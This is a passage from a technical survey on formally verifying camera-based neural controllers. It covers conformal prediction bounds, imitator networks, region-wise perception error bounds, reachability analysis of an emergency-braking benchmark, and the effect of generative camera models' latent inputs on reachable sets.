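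In the lane-keeping example, suppose the score is the largest distance between the real vehicle's offset and the modelled one, and the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 0.004. If the verified tube reaches an offset of 0.03, inflating it by 0.004 gives 0.034, which is within the limit of 0.05. A new run then stays in the lane with a probability of at least 95 per cent, as long as conditions match those of the calibration runs. This probability is over the random choice of both the calibration runs and the new run.

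### Imitating the controller with smaller networks

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, used this method to avoid modelling the camera altogether. They objected that learned generators are unproven and that engineers have to rebuild a geometric model for each system. Instead, they trained a small network c to map the state directly to the action that the image controller would take. In the notation used earlier, c imitates the combined function C(P(s)), so the loop to verify becomes

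s(t+1) = f(s(t), c(s(t)))

The image controllers in the experiments had ten or twelve convolutional layers and took a 64-by-64 image and a velocity as input. Each imitator had two layers of 20 neurons and took only a state of two or four numbers. Existing verification tools can handle a control loop that small.

Geng and colleagues collected training data by running the image controller from random starting states and recording the state and action at every step. They trained the imitator to reproduce the actions while keeping its Lipschitz constant small. This constant limits how fast the output can change. If it is 3, moving the state by 0.01 changes the action by at most 0.03. A smaller constant tends to give tighter reachable sets, but it can make the imitation less accurate. In the extreme case, a network with a constant of zero outputs the same action in every state.

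The training procedure computes one direction that would reduce the imitation error and another that would reduce the Lipschitz constant. If the two are compatible, it steps in the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it removes the part of the imitation step that would raise the Lipschitz constant and takes the remaining step.

A single small network could not imitate the controller well everywhere, so they divided the initial states and trained several networks. They used four for two of the tasks and ten for the third. Where the measured gap was too large, they split the region further and retrained. Where the gap was acceptable but the tube was too loose to prove the property, they retrained with a smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

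### Inflating by states or by actions

*Bridging Dimensions* tests two ways to account for the remaining gap. The first compares trajectories. The real system and the imitating one start from the same state, and the score is the largest distance between them at any step:

score = max over t of ‖s_real(t) − s_imitator(t)‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences in all the state variables. If β is the conformal bound on this score, inflation enlarges each set in the imitator's tube to include every state within β of it. Inflation starts only after the tube is complete, so enlarging the set at one step doesn't affect the next.

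The second compares actions, scoring each run by the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs. The conformal bound on this score is γ. At every step, the verifier widens the imitator's range of actions by γ on both sides before applying the dynamics. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the effects of the widening accumulate.

The lane-keeping loop shows when each is tighter. Suppose the imitator removes a fifth of the offset at each step, and the real controller's correction always differs from the imitator's by 0.001 at the same state. Action inflation must allow for all these differences pushing the same way. Even if the analysis tracks exactly how the action depends on the state, the extra half-width h follows h(t+1) = 0.8·h(t) + 0.001. It is 0.001 after one step, 0.0018 after two and 0.0049 after 20.

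If the differences alternate in direction, they mostly cancel, and the two trajectories are never more than 0.001 apart. Trajectory inflation then adds 0.001 at every step. But if the differences are all in the same direction, the trajectory score over 20 steps is 0.0049, and trajectory inflation adds that amount even at step 0, when both vehicles are in the same place. In that case, action inflation is tighter in the early steps and grows to the same size by the end.

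The action score also has to specify the states at which the two controllers' actions are compared, because the two systems are in different states by the middle of a run. The main text of *Bridging Dimensions* compares each controller's action at its own system's state, while the pseudocode in the appendix compares both actions at the real system's state. The pseudocode version is safer because a set computation that links each action to the state that caused it adds γ to the imitator's output at that state, so γ has to bound the difference between the two controllers' actions there.

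For both methods, Geng and colleagues state that the inflated tube contains the real system's entire reachable tube with probability at least 1 − α. The ranking argument supports only the weaker claim that a run from one randomly drawn starting state stays inside the inflated tube with that probability.

### Results against a purely statistical method

The experiments used a simulator in place of the real system and covered three standard tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill ("mountain car"). In each task, the property was that the system is inside a goal set at the end, after 20 to 60 steps.

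Geng and colleagues divided the pendulum's initial states into 64 regions and the mountain car's into 72, and sampled 60 runs in each. The 95 per cent bound is the 58th smallest of the 60 scores, because (60 + 1) × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58. They chose 60 because it is fairly small but still leaves the most extreme scores above the bound.

They then verified much smaller cells, around 40,000 for the pendulum. To check the results, they simulated ten runs from each cell and counted the cell as truly safe if all ten reached the goal. The baseline applied conformal prediction to the same data without reachability analysis.

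| Share of truly safe cells verified | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
| Trajectory inflation, one imitator | 46.6% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Trajectory inflation, several imitators | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Action inflation, one imitator | 6.0% | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| Action inflation, several imitators | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |

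With several imitators, trajectory inflation verified more safe cells than the purely statistical method on every task, while action inflation did so only on the cart and pole. With a single imitator, action inflation verified almost nothing on the pendulum, because one small network could not match the image controller's actions closely enough, and the wide action ranges made the tubes too loose. The trajectory bounds were so small that the inflated tubes looked the same as the originals when plotted.

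Verifying more cells would be worthless if many of the verdicts were wrong. But for every method and task, at least 96 per cent of the cells declared safe were truly safe, which is above the 95 per cent target. (These labels themselves come from sampling.)

*End-to-end safety verification of high-dimensional controllers* (Ruchkin and Geng, 2024), a poster on the work, reports an F1 score 5 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the purely data-driven approach. The F1 score combines the share of safe cells found with the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct. Trajectory inflation with several imitators achieved this gain. Action inflation with several imitators scored about 22 points below the statistical method on both the pendulum and the mountain car.

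The setup assumes that each state produces exactly one image. To test this assumption, Geng and colleagues added random noise to the state before rendering the image. At the higher of the two noise levels they tabulate, the share of safe cells verified with trajectory inflation fell from 79 to 53 per cent for the pendulum and from 72 to 42 per cent for the mountain car. The share of "safe" verdicts that were correct hardly changed.

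### Bounding the perception error region by region

When a separate perception network estimates the state, as in the work of Hsieh and colleagues, researchers can measure the gap in that estimate. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, used conformal prediction to bound it. They write the network's output as

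y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should report, such as the position, and v is its error.

The simplest method scores each run by its largest error and applies the resulting bound everywhere. If the network is accurate in most places and poor in a few, this bound is needlessly loose in most places. For example, if errors reach 0.1 near the top of a hill and 0.01 elsewhere, the verifier has to allow for an error close to 0.1 at every step. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into M regions and compute a separate bound for each.

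A run can pass through several regions, and the guarantee fails if the error exceeds the bound in any of them. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so giving each of the M regions a failure probability of α/M keeps the total within α. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each region's bound must hold with a probability of about 99.3 per cent. *Bridging Dimensions* could cover a single run without splitting α this way, because its regions divided the starting states and each run starts in only one.

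For each run and region, the score is the largest error at any time the vehicle is in that region. It therefore covers every step and every return visit, and the failure probability does not have to be divided among time steps. Separate bounds for each of T steps would each have a failure probability of α/T. With α = 5 per cent and 90 steps, that is 0.056 per cent per step, and a finite bound would require at least 1,799 calibration runs, compared with 139 when α is divided among seven regions.

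Adding regions still moves each bound further into the tail of its region's errors. With 1,500 calibration runs, a single global bound would be the 1,426th smallest score, whereas each of seven regional bounds is the 1,491st. Dividing the space therefore helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to make up for this.

### Choosing the regions

Waite and colleagues use box-shaped regions and search for the boundaries that should give the tightest tubes. Computing a tube for every candidate would take too long, so they instead minimise the sum of the error bounds over all recorded states, with more weight on frequently visited regions. An improved version also multiplies each term by 0.9 to the power of the time step, because early errors enlarge every later set. An error at step 10 therefore counts about a third as much as one at the start.

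Moving a boundary can change which runs determine the bounds and make the bounds jump, so gradient-based optimisation is unsuitable. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate partitions, combines the better ones and makes random changes, performed best among the searches. It used 500 runs to choose the regions. A separate 1,500 runs then set the final bounds, because reusing the first 500 would have broken exchangeability.

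They tested the method on the mountain car, using a network that estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600 greyscale image and giving the controller the true velocity. They trained the network on images with varying contrast but tested it on blurred images, which produced large errors in some positions and small ones in others. The calibration runs had the same blur, so the conformal bounds accounted for it.

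The table gives the width of the largest reachable set over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Number of regions | Equal-width regions | Regions chosen by genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 |

With a single global bound, the largest set covered more than half of the track. Seven optimised regions made it about eight times narrower. Cutting the track into seven equal parts achieved most of that reduction, but equal parts are unreliable, since five of them gave a set more than twice as wide as four did. An existing method that optimises a separate bound for each time step, without dividing α equally among the steps, gave a width of 0.225. Three or more optimised regions gave a narrower set.

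The tighter sets take longer to compute. When a reachable set overlaps a boundary between regions, the verifier has to split it into branches and apply a different error bound to each. Average computing time rose from 1,066 seconds with one region to 5,249 seconds with seven. It would have been 11,605 seconds if the verifier had not discarded branches that lay entirely inside others.

### Unequal shares and a racing car

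*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by letting regions have different failure probabilities instead of equal ones, as long as they add up to α. Suppose that α is 5 per cent and that there are two regions and 1,000 calibration runs. Equal shares of 2.5 per cent set the error bound at the 976th smallest score in both regions. If a few runs have very large errors in one region, giving that region 4 per cent lowers its bound to the 961st score and leaves more of the extreme errors above it. The other region gets 1 per cent and uses its 991st score, which loosens its bound only slightly if its errors are all small.

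The genetic algorithm now chooses the shares together with the boundaries. This made little difference in the experiments. On the mountain car with two regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 9.50 over all steps, compared with 9.85 for equal shares. With seven regions, both versions gave 4.36.

Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner between walls. Its perception system reads 21 laser distance measurements instead of a camera image, and is least accurate near the corner. They divided the floor plan into 20 boxes, with four cuts in one direction and three in the other. Only nine boxes contained recorded positions, so they merged the empty ones with their neighbours to give every position a bound.

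| 95% bounds, best result for each measure | Regional bounds | Time-step bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: summed width of sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Racing car: summed area of sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: verified distance from walls | 21.1 cm | 20.0 cm |

The regional bounds reduced the total width by about a fifth on the mountain car, but took 256 hours to compute instead of 48. On the racing car, the advantage almost disappeared, possibly because the car follows nearly the same route every time, so its position can already be roughly predicted from the time step. The regional bounds were also more conservative than necessary. In the best racing-car result by area, they held in 97.5 per cent of test runs, against a target of 95 per cent. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound.

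The racing car's controller causes a different difficulty. It always steers fully left or fully right, so the verifier has to follow both directions whenever the computed set allows either. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by grouping similar ones and enclosing each group in a larger set. With a limit of 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and proved only that the car stays 9 centimetres from the walls. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 21 centimetres. Higher limits reduced the total area slightly but did not improve the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the number of branches becomes large.

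### What each method needs

| Where the gap is measured | Data from each calibration run | What the verifier must know |
|---|---|---|
| States | True state at every step | Dynamics and imitator |
| Actions | True state and controller's action at every step | Dynamics and imitator |
| Perception error | True state and network's estimate at every step | Dynamics, controller, and what the network is meant to estimate |

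These methods don't require an equation for the camera or even the weights of the network that reads the images, because researchers only need to run the network and record its outputs. But they all require the true state at every step, which a vehicle on an ordinary road can't measure exactly. Geng and colleagues envisage collecting the data in a controlled test facility, with extra positioning sensors or people labelling the images. Training the imitators takes more runs, and Ruchkin and Geng list reducing the need for paired, labelled trajectories as future work.

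The choice of score also determines which errors the bound covers. *Bridging Dimensions* assumes that the equations of motion are exact. If they were slightly wrong, real trajectories would drift away from the imitator's. The trajectory score would include that drift, but action and perception scores would not, because the verifier would still use the wrong equations to compute the next state.

A new controller generally requires new calibration runs, even when the perception network stays the same, because the new controller may take the vehicle to places where the network makes different errors. Waite and colleagues assume the data come from the controller under analysis and leave data from other controllers to future work.

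Imitation also works for a controller that produces no state estimate, but the reachable sets are then computed for the imitator instead of the network that will drive the car. A learned camera model lets the computation include the original controller. Later papers use the same ranking of scores to bound the error the camera model introduces.

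## 2024 to 2026: tighter analysis of the emergency braking benchmark

A learned camera model joined to the original controller is a much larger network than the small imitators and is much harder to bound tightly. On the automatic emergency braking benchmark (AEBS), Cai and colleagues left 39 per cent of the cells unresolved in 2024. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell using the same camera model and controller, which shows how much the result depends on the verifier.

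### The braking task

A car approaches a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a driving simulator. As in the braking task described earlier, the state consists of the gap d and the speed v, but the constants are different. The gap is up to 60 metres and the speed up to 30 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller outputs a brake command u between 0 and 1, and the state changes as follows:

d ← d − 0.05·v

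v ← v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u)

The car must stop before the gap reaches zero. It slows by 2.53 m/s every second even when the controller does not brake. The analysis covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, just long enough for a car starting at 30 m/s to stop without braking.

In the controller, a convolutional network called the perception head estimates the gap from a 32-by-32 greyscale frame, and a second network computes the brake command from this estimate and the true speed. The camera model is a cGAN that takes the gap and four latents as input. Each latent lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and can change at every step. The verifier divides the state space into a 100 × 100 grid, with each cell covering 0.6 metres of gap and 0.3 m/s of speed.

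The equations of motion alone determine the result for much of this grid. From 10 m/s, the car stops in about 6.6 metres at full braking and in about 20 metres with no braking, so at that speed the controller affects the outcome only for gaps between those two distances. By the same calculation, about 3,300 cells in the grid contain states from which even full braking can't prevent a collision. In another 3,776 cells, the car always stops in time even without braking. Only the remaining 2,900 or so test the controller.

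### Composing a single step

If a cell covers speeds from 6 to 6.3 m/s, and the brake command rises steadily from 0.2 at the lowest speed to 0.8 at the highest, the cars' speeds after one step range from 5.82 to 5.96 m/s.

An analysis that first computes the range of brake commands and then combines it with the range of speeds includes impossible pairs of speed and command, such as a car at 6 m/s that brakes at 0.8 and a car at 6.3 m/s that brakes at 0.2. The resulting speed range is 5.66 to 6.12 m/s, more than three times as wide as the true one. This is the one-step error that Cai and colleagues found in the taxiing analysis.

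Their remedy is composition, which bounds the camera model, the controller and the equations of motion as one function. This preserves the link between each speed and its brake command, although some error remains because the network bounds are still approximate.

The simplest way to compose the system is to add the equations of motion to the network as a final layer. This works for the braking task because its equations are linear. The method failed for the taxiing aircraft, whose heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle. The verification tool's first rough range for that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite, so the tool did not produce a finite bound.

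For the aircraft, Cai and colleagues instead passed star sets exactly through the network and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. For one starting cell, this reduced the number of cells counted as reachable after one step from 18 to 13. But the exact method requires a moderately sized network with only ReLU activations, so it can't be used on the braking system.

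### Unrolling several steps

Composition doesn't remove the multi-step error, which comes from rounding each reachable set outwards to whole cells. The effect is clearest in the cell with the largest gaps (59.4 to 60 metres) and lowest speeds (0 to 0.3 m/s).

In one step, a car in this cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres, so the smallest possible gap is 59.385 metres. This is just inside the neighbouring cell, so the analysis counts that whole cell as reachable, down to 58.8 metres. The next step starts from there and adds another cell. In the analysis, a nearly stationary car therefore advances 60 centimetres per step until it hits an obstacle 60 metres away. Cars usually pass through these low speeds as they stop, and the one-step method could not prove any cell safe.

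Unrolling makes the rounding less frequent. The verifier connects m copies of the composed system in series and bounds the state after m steps directly from the starting state. It also has to compute the reachable sets after 1 to m−1 steps, because otherwise it could miss a collision in between.

With m = 2, the creeping car loses at least 0.25 m/s without braking, and an average brake command of 0.09 is enough to stop it. Stopping it in one step would require a command of 0.64. This is probably why the two-step method proves the cell safe and the one-step method doesn't.

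Unrolling also gave a tighter reachable set for the aircraft. When the set stopped changing, it covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition alone and 240 with two unrolled steps.

The cost rises quickly because every extra step adds another copy of the camera model and controller, with more ReLUs whose bounds can loosen. It also adds a fresh set of latents, so the braking system has 6 inputs with one step, 10 with two and 14 with three. Unrolling all 238 steps would require 238 copies and 954 inputs. For the aircraft, computing time rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 hours with two. For the braking system, it rose from 125 GPU-hours with one step to 374 with three, which was as far as Cai and colleagues went. (Their appendix links these times to a controller running at 10 Hz, while the 2026 papers cite 374 GPU-hours for the 20 Hz version.)

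### What three steps could prove

Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell and marked the cell unsafe if any run crashed. For the other cells, they computed which cells the car could reach after m steps, then worked backwards from a collision, much as Katz and colleagues had done from the runway edge.

They also tried slower controllers. The table gives the number of cells in each category:

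| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Verified, 1 step | Verified, 2 steps | Verified, 3 steps | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The appendix to the paper swaps the 20 Hz and 5 Hz labels, but the main text gives them in this order.)

Slowing the controller from 20 to 10 Hz made the car slightly less safe but more than doubled the number of verified cells. As with the taxiing aircraft, a slower controller takes fewer steps, so the analysis involves less rounding. This suggests that many of the cells unresolved at 20 Hz were safe and that rounding had kept them from being verified.

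The method also handled a larger controller with self-attention layers and colour images at 10 Hz. It verified 5,707 cells, almost as many as for the smaller controller at that rate, but took about 3,600 hours.

### Cells that are safe without braking

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returned to the 3,868 unresolved cells at 20 Hz. It resolved 1,116 of them in 120 GPU-hours, 1,105 without analyzing the networks. Since the brake command can't be negative, the car always slows by at least 2.53 m/s every second. A cell is therefore safe if its smallest gap is longer than the distance a car at the cell's highest speed needs to stop without braking.

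At 20 Hz, the 2024 analysis left unresolved 1,105 of the 3,776 cells that are safe without braking. That leaves 2,671, almost exactly the 2,669 cells it verified, and rounding in the published constants could explain the difference. So in nearly every verified cell, the car would have stopped even if the controller had never braked. The proof was valid, but it showed almost nothing about the controller. At 10 Hz, the same method verified 5,739 cells, many more than the 3,776 that are safe without braking, so it can produce informative proofs when there is less rounding.

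### Combining several analyses

Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole grid with a procedure that starts with the test that needs the least computation. They sampled 5,000 starting states and latent sequences per cell, then ran a more targeted search, and rechecked crashes in higher-precision arithmetic. They found crashes in 3,464 cells, one more than were found in 2024.

For the other cells, forward analysis computes a box around the reachable states at each step. It keeps the computed bounds instead of rounding them out to whole cells, so the second step in the creeping example starts from a minimum gap of 59.385 metres rather than 58.8. A cell is safe if the upper bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the gap is still positive.

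When the bounds are too loose, the procedure tunes the free slopes in the linear relaxations and splits the cell into as many as 36 pieces. It used 144 pieces for three difficult cells. A cell counts as verified only if every piece passes.

The procedure also includes symbolic analysis, which unrolls several steps much as Cai and colleagues did. *Closing the Loop* contrasts this with forward analysis, which replaces the reachable set with a box at every step and so loses the relationship between gap and speed. Symbolic analysis preserves that relationship by expressing later states as linear bounds in the starting state and all the latents. It takes much longer, so the procedure uses it only for cells that remain unresolved.

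### Working backwards from a collision

The last method identifies the states that could lead to a collision. It extends an approach that Akinwande, Katz and colleagues developed for controllers that read the state directly (*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026).

The lane-keeping loop from the first section shows why this can help. The next offset is s − 0.2·y, where the reported offset y equals the current offset s, and the limit is ±0.05. Forward intervals computed without using y = s crossed that limit at step 9.

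Now start from the upper limit and ask which offsets inside the lane could lead to a next offset above 0.05:

1. Anywhere in the lane, y lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The correction can therefore push the vehicle outwards by at most 0.01, so only offsets above 0.04 could lead out of the lane.
2. For offsets between 0.04 and 0.05, y also lies between 0.04 and 0.05. The correction then moves the vehicle inwards by at least 0.008, and the next offset is at most 0.042.

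No offset can cross the upper limit, and the same argument works for the lower one, so the vehicle never leaves the lane. This proof uses the same crude intervals as the failed forward analysis but applies them to a narrow region near the limit, where the range of y is small.

FABRIC does this for more complicated systems. It starts with the whole operating range and finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable among states that could lead to the unsafe set. It then repeats the search inside the resulting box and stops when the box no longer shrinks much. To go back further, it uses this box as the new target.

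The result is an over-approximation of the states that could lead to a collision. If the forward reachable set at some step doesn't overlap it, the forward analysis can stop there, without computing a box for every remaining step. For example, suppose that after some braking, every possible gap is at least 4 metres and every possible speed is at most 4 m/s. The car needs at most 3.3 metres to stop, so it can't hit the obstacle.

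However, a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. The controller computes an action from a state, and there is no simple way to reverse this, so the verifier has to search for earlier states while also modelling the forward step from each of them. FABRIC therefore uses backward analysis for at most a quarter of the time horizon. In two of its tests, backward analysis covered the last 5 of 20 steps and the last 3 of 50.

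### Where the unresolved cells went

The combined procedure verified 6,536 cells and found crashes in the other 3,464. Subtracting the cells that Cai and colleagues had already settled shows what happened to their 3,868 unresolved cells:

| Analysis that settled the cell | Cells |
|---|---|
| Forward analysis | 2,208 |
| Backward analysis | 1,105 |
| Tuned bounds and splitting | 551 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 |
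| Crash found by sampling | 1 |

Backward analysis settled 3,774 cells in total, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had verified. It may deserve less credit than this suggests. The total is only two short of the number of cells that are safe without braking, and the 1,105 newly settled cells match the number that *Closing the Loop* had settled with the same physical argument. They are almost certainly the same cells. A forward analysis that uses the fact that the brake command can't be negative should be able to prove them too, so these counts don't show that the greyscale benchmark needed backward analysis. (In the colour version, backward analysis verified 4,216 cells, more than can be safe without braking.)

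The 2,762 cells verified by the other methods are more informative, because in these cells the car's safety depends on how the controller responds to the generated images. Only three of them needed symbolic analysis, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it contributed so little. Unrolling was the main improvement in 2024, when the analysis rounded to whole cells. Forward analysis without that rounding may have left few cells that needed unrolling.

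Resolving the whole grid took 1,043 GPU-hours, of which about 1,030 went on previously unresolved cells. The procedure settled more than 80 per cent of the grid in the first 160 GPU-hours and took about 880 more to settle the rest. The total can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure of 374 GPU-hours, because Cai and colleagues added up times from machines with different hardware. The new bounds use 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU. Akinwande and colleagues checked for discrepancies using 64-bit arithmetic, but they don't claim that the proof covers every rounding error in the software.

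Of the 3,868 unresolved cells, 3,867 turned out to be safe. Both analyses used the same camera model, latents and controller, so the gap in the 2024 result came from the verifier. A large unresolved region is therefore weak evidence that a camera model is too variable to verify.

But the verifier considered only a tiny fraction of the images that the generator can produce at each distance. According to its published description, the generator's four latents follow a standard normal distribution, while the verifier restricts each one to ±0.01. Only about four in every billion random draws would put all four within those limits. A wider range of latents could leave many cells unresolved even with the better analysis.

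## Why random inputs in a learned camera model widen reachable sets

The latent inputs of a cGAN let it produce many images for the same state. Nobody knows which latent value matches the next camera frame, so a sound analysis has to allow every value in a chosen range. If S is a cell of states and Z is the box of allowed latent values, the verifier must bound the controller's action for every generated image g(s, z) with s in S and z in Z. Even if S shrinks to a single state, the verifier must still consider many images, and the controller may respond differently to each one.

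### Adding a latent to the lane-keeping loop

In the lane-keeping loop from the first section, the camera and controller reported the vehicle's offset s perfectly, and the steering removed a fifth of the reported offset y at each step. Now suppose that a latent disturbs the report:

y(t) = s(t) + 0.5·z(t), with z(t) between −0.8 and 0.8

The report can now be wrong by up to 0.4. Substituting it into the steering rule gives

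s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.2·y(t) = 0.8·s(t) − 0.1·z(t)

The first term shrinks the offset as before, but the second can push the vehicle by up to 0.08 in either direction at every step. If the analysis tracks how y depends on s, the half-width h of the reachable set follows h(t+1) = 0.8·h(t) + 0.08. Plain intervals, which ignore this dependence, give h(t+1) = 1.2·h(t) + 0.08.

| Step | No latent, dependence kept | Latent, dependence kept | No latent, plain intervals | Latent, plain intervals |
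|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.27 | 0.025 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.36 | 0.062 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 15 |

The 0.40 is exact for the surrogate system, not an overestimate by the verifier, because a run in which z equals −0.8 at every step reaches it. Splitting the initial cell would barely reduce it, since a vehicle that starts exactly on the centre line can still be 0.395 away from it after 20 steps. If the lane allows an offset of 0.05, the surrogate can leave the lane in the first step, so no verifier could prove it safe.

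The increase from 0.40 to 15 comes from the verifier. In the real loop, a push of 0.08 at the first step fades to about 0.001 by step 20, because the steering corrects it. Plain intervals don't capture this correction and multiply the push by 1.2 at each later step, so it grows to about 2.6. A latent therefore widens the reachable set far more when the verifier is loose.

### Choosing the size of the box

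The final half-width of the reachable set in this loop is about half the limit on the latent variable z. With z limited to ±0.05 instead of ±0.8, the vehicle never gets more than 0.025 from the centre line, and the proof succeeds. Whether the proof succeeds therefore depends on the choice of limit.

The task sets the limits on a state variable. For example, the taxiing aircraft's offset matters only up to 10 metres, where the runway ends. A latent has no unit, and Akinwande and colleagues object that a box of latent values doesn't correspond to any clear range of conditions. Geng, Zhou and colleagues make the same objection in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (2025), one of several versions of their paper.

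The published limits vary widely. Katz and colleagues settled on ±0.8, while the emergency braking benchmark uses ±0.01. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues used ±0.8 for the comparisons and ±0.1 for an illustration. The revised paper uses ±0.8 and ±0.05.

The same limit on a latent can cover different shares of its values, depending on the latent's distribution. Katz and colleagues drew their latents uniformly between −1 and 1, so ±0.8 contains 80 per cent of each latent's training values. For a latent with a standard normal distribution, it contains only 58 per cent.

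Katz and colleagues checked the narrower range of latent values by measuring recall again, and found that the generator still reproduced the training images about as well. This suggests that the discarded values had contributed few useful images. It doesn't show that all the remaining values are needed, because recall doesn't fall when a generator produces extra images that no camera would take.

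Reachability analysis also treats rare latent values the same as common ones. In the lane-keeping loop, the vehicle's offset approaches the bound of 0.40 only if z stays near the same end of its range for many steps in a row. If z were drawn uniformly and independently at each step, the standard deviation of the offset after 20 steps would be about 0.08, a fifth of the bound. A proof must still cover the extreme sequence, because the box contains it.

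### Latents that change at every step

Cai and colleagues define the reachable set with a separate environment value for each step, and Akinwande and colleagues also let the latents vary independently from step to step. This choice is cautious because it includes every run in which conditions stay the same, but it also includes runs that could hardly happen, such as those in which the light switches between noon and dusk 20 times a second.

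In the loop above, this freedom costs nothing, because the worst sequence keeps z at one extreme throughout. It matters if the controller overcorrects, so that the vehicle swings across the centre line at every step. For example, take

s(t+1) = −0.8·s(t) + 0.1·z(t)

with the vehicle starting at s = 0. If z stays at 0.8, the offsets are 0.08, 0.016, 0.067, 0.026 and so on, settling near 0.044. If z can change, the worst sequence alternates between 0.8 and −0.8, so that every push is in the direction in which the vehicle is already swinging. The offsets are then 0.08, −0.144, 0.195 and −0.236, and their size approaches 0.4. The reachable set becomes five times as wide as the largest offset under a constant latent would require.

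A verifier can treat a constant condition as an extra state variable that never changes. Geng and colleagues do this with brake strength and the small constant deceleration in a four-variable version of their braking task. Splitting the variable's range can then shrink the reachable set. In the overcorrecting loop, dividing the range of z into 16 equal pieces and analysing each with plain intervals is enough to show that the vehicle stays within 0.08. Splitting would not shrink the set if z could change at every step, because a run could move from one piece to another.

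Holding the latent constant would be unsound for a condition that changes during the run. On the runway, the dashes of the centre line move through the picture as the aircraft taxis, and a constant latent would leave out that movement. Letting the latent vary freely would allow the dashes to jump around. Chakraborty and Bansal avoided both problems in their analysis of the same task by making the position along the runway a third state variable, which changes according to the equations of motion.

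### Wider pixels and looser network bounds

Latents also make the controller harder to bound. Suppose one of its units computes ReLU(p − 0.5), where p is the brightness of a pixel. If p varies between 0.60 and 0.62 across a cell, the input to the ReLU stays positive, so linear relaxation is exact.

If a latent spreads p between 0.45 and 0.77, the unit's input ranges from −0.05 to 0.27, so the relaxation has to enclose the bend at zero. Its upper line allows an output of 0.042 at the bend, where the true output is zero. The latent widens the range of actual inputs to the unit, and the relaxation adds outputs that the unit can't produce for those inputs. In a controller that reads thousands of pixels, this can happen at many units in every layer.

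Katz and colleagues split the latent range into pieces, which reduces the second kind of width. But the final range for each cell still has to include the results from every piece. As Cai and colleagues point out, the grid in that analysis divides only the states, so the range for every cell has to cover the entire latent box.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pendulum by computing the range of each pixel for angles between 0.81 and 0.82 radians and a similarly narrow range of angular velocities. With two latents between −0.1 and 0.1, the cGAN's bounds allowed the pendulum to cover pixels that should have been background, and added noise to the rest of the background. The bounds from their deterministic world model (DWM), which has no latents, varied mainly around the moving object.

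### How much wider the sets become

The revised paper by Geng and colleagues compares cGAN and DWM camera models using the same verifier on ten starting boxes per benchmark. With the cGAN, the interval between the lower and upper bounds on the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times as wide as with the DWM, and the reachable tubes were 2.0 to 637 times as large.

These large ratios don't by themselves determine the verdicts. A tube many times larger than necessary can still fit inside the goal set, and slight excess width can leave a cell unresolved if the cell starts close to failure. Ten boxes per task is a small sample for judging how often each case occurs.

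The December 2025 version reports verdicts for whole grids of cells, 3,600 for the cart and pole, 6,400 for the mountain car and 5,000 for the pendulum. In each task, the system had to be in a goal set after 20 steps. To label the cells, Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each one with the true images and counted the cell as successful only if every run reached the goal. They then compared these labels with the verifier's verdicts:

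| Task | F1, DWM | F1, cGAN | Recall, DWM | Recall, cGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mountain car | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Recall here is the share of "positive" cells that the verifier identified. Precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were correct, was 1 everywhere except for the cGAN on the mountain car, where it was 0.67.

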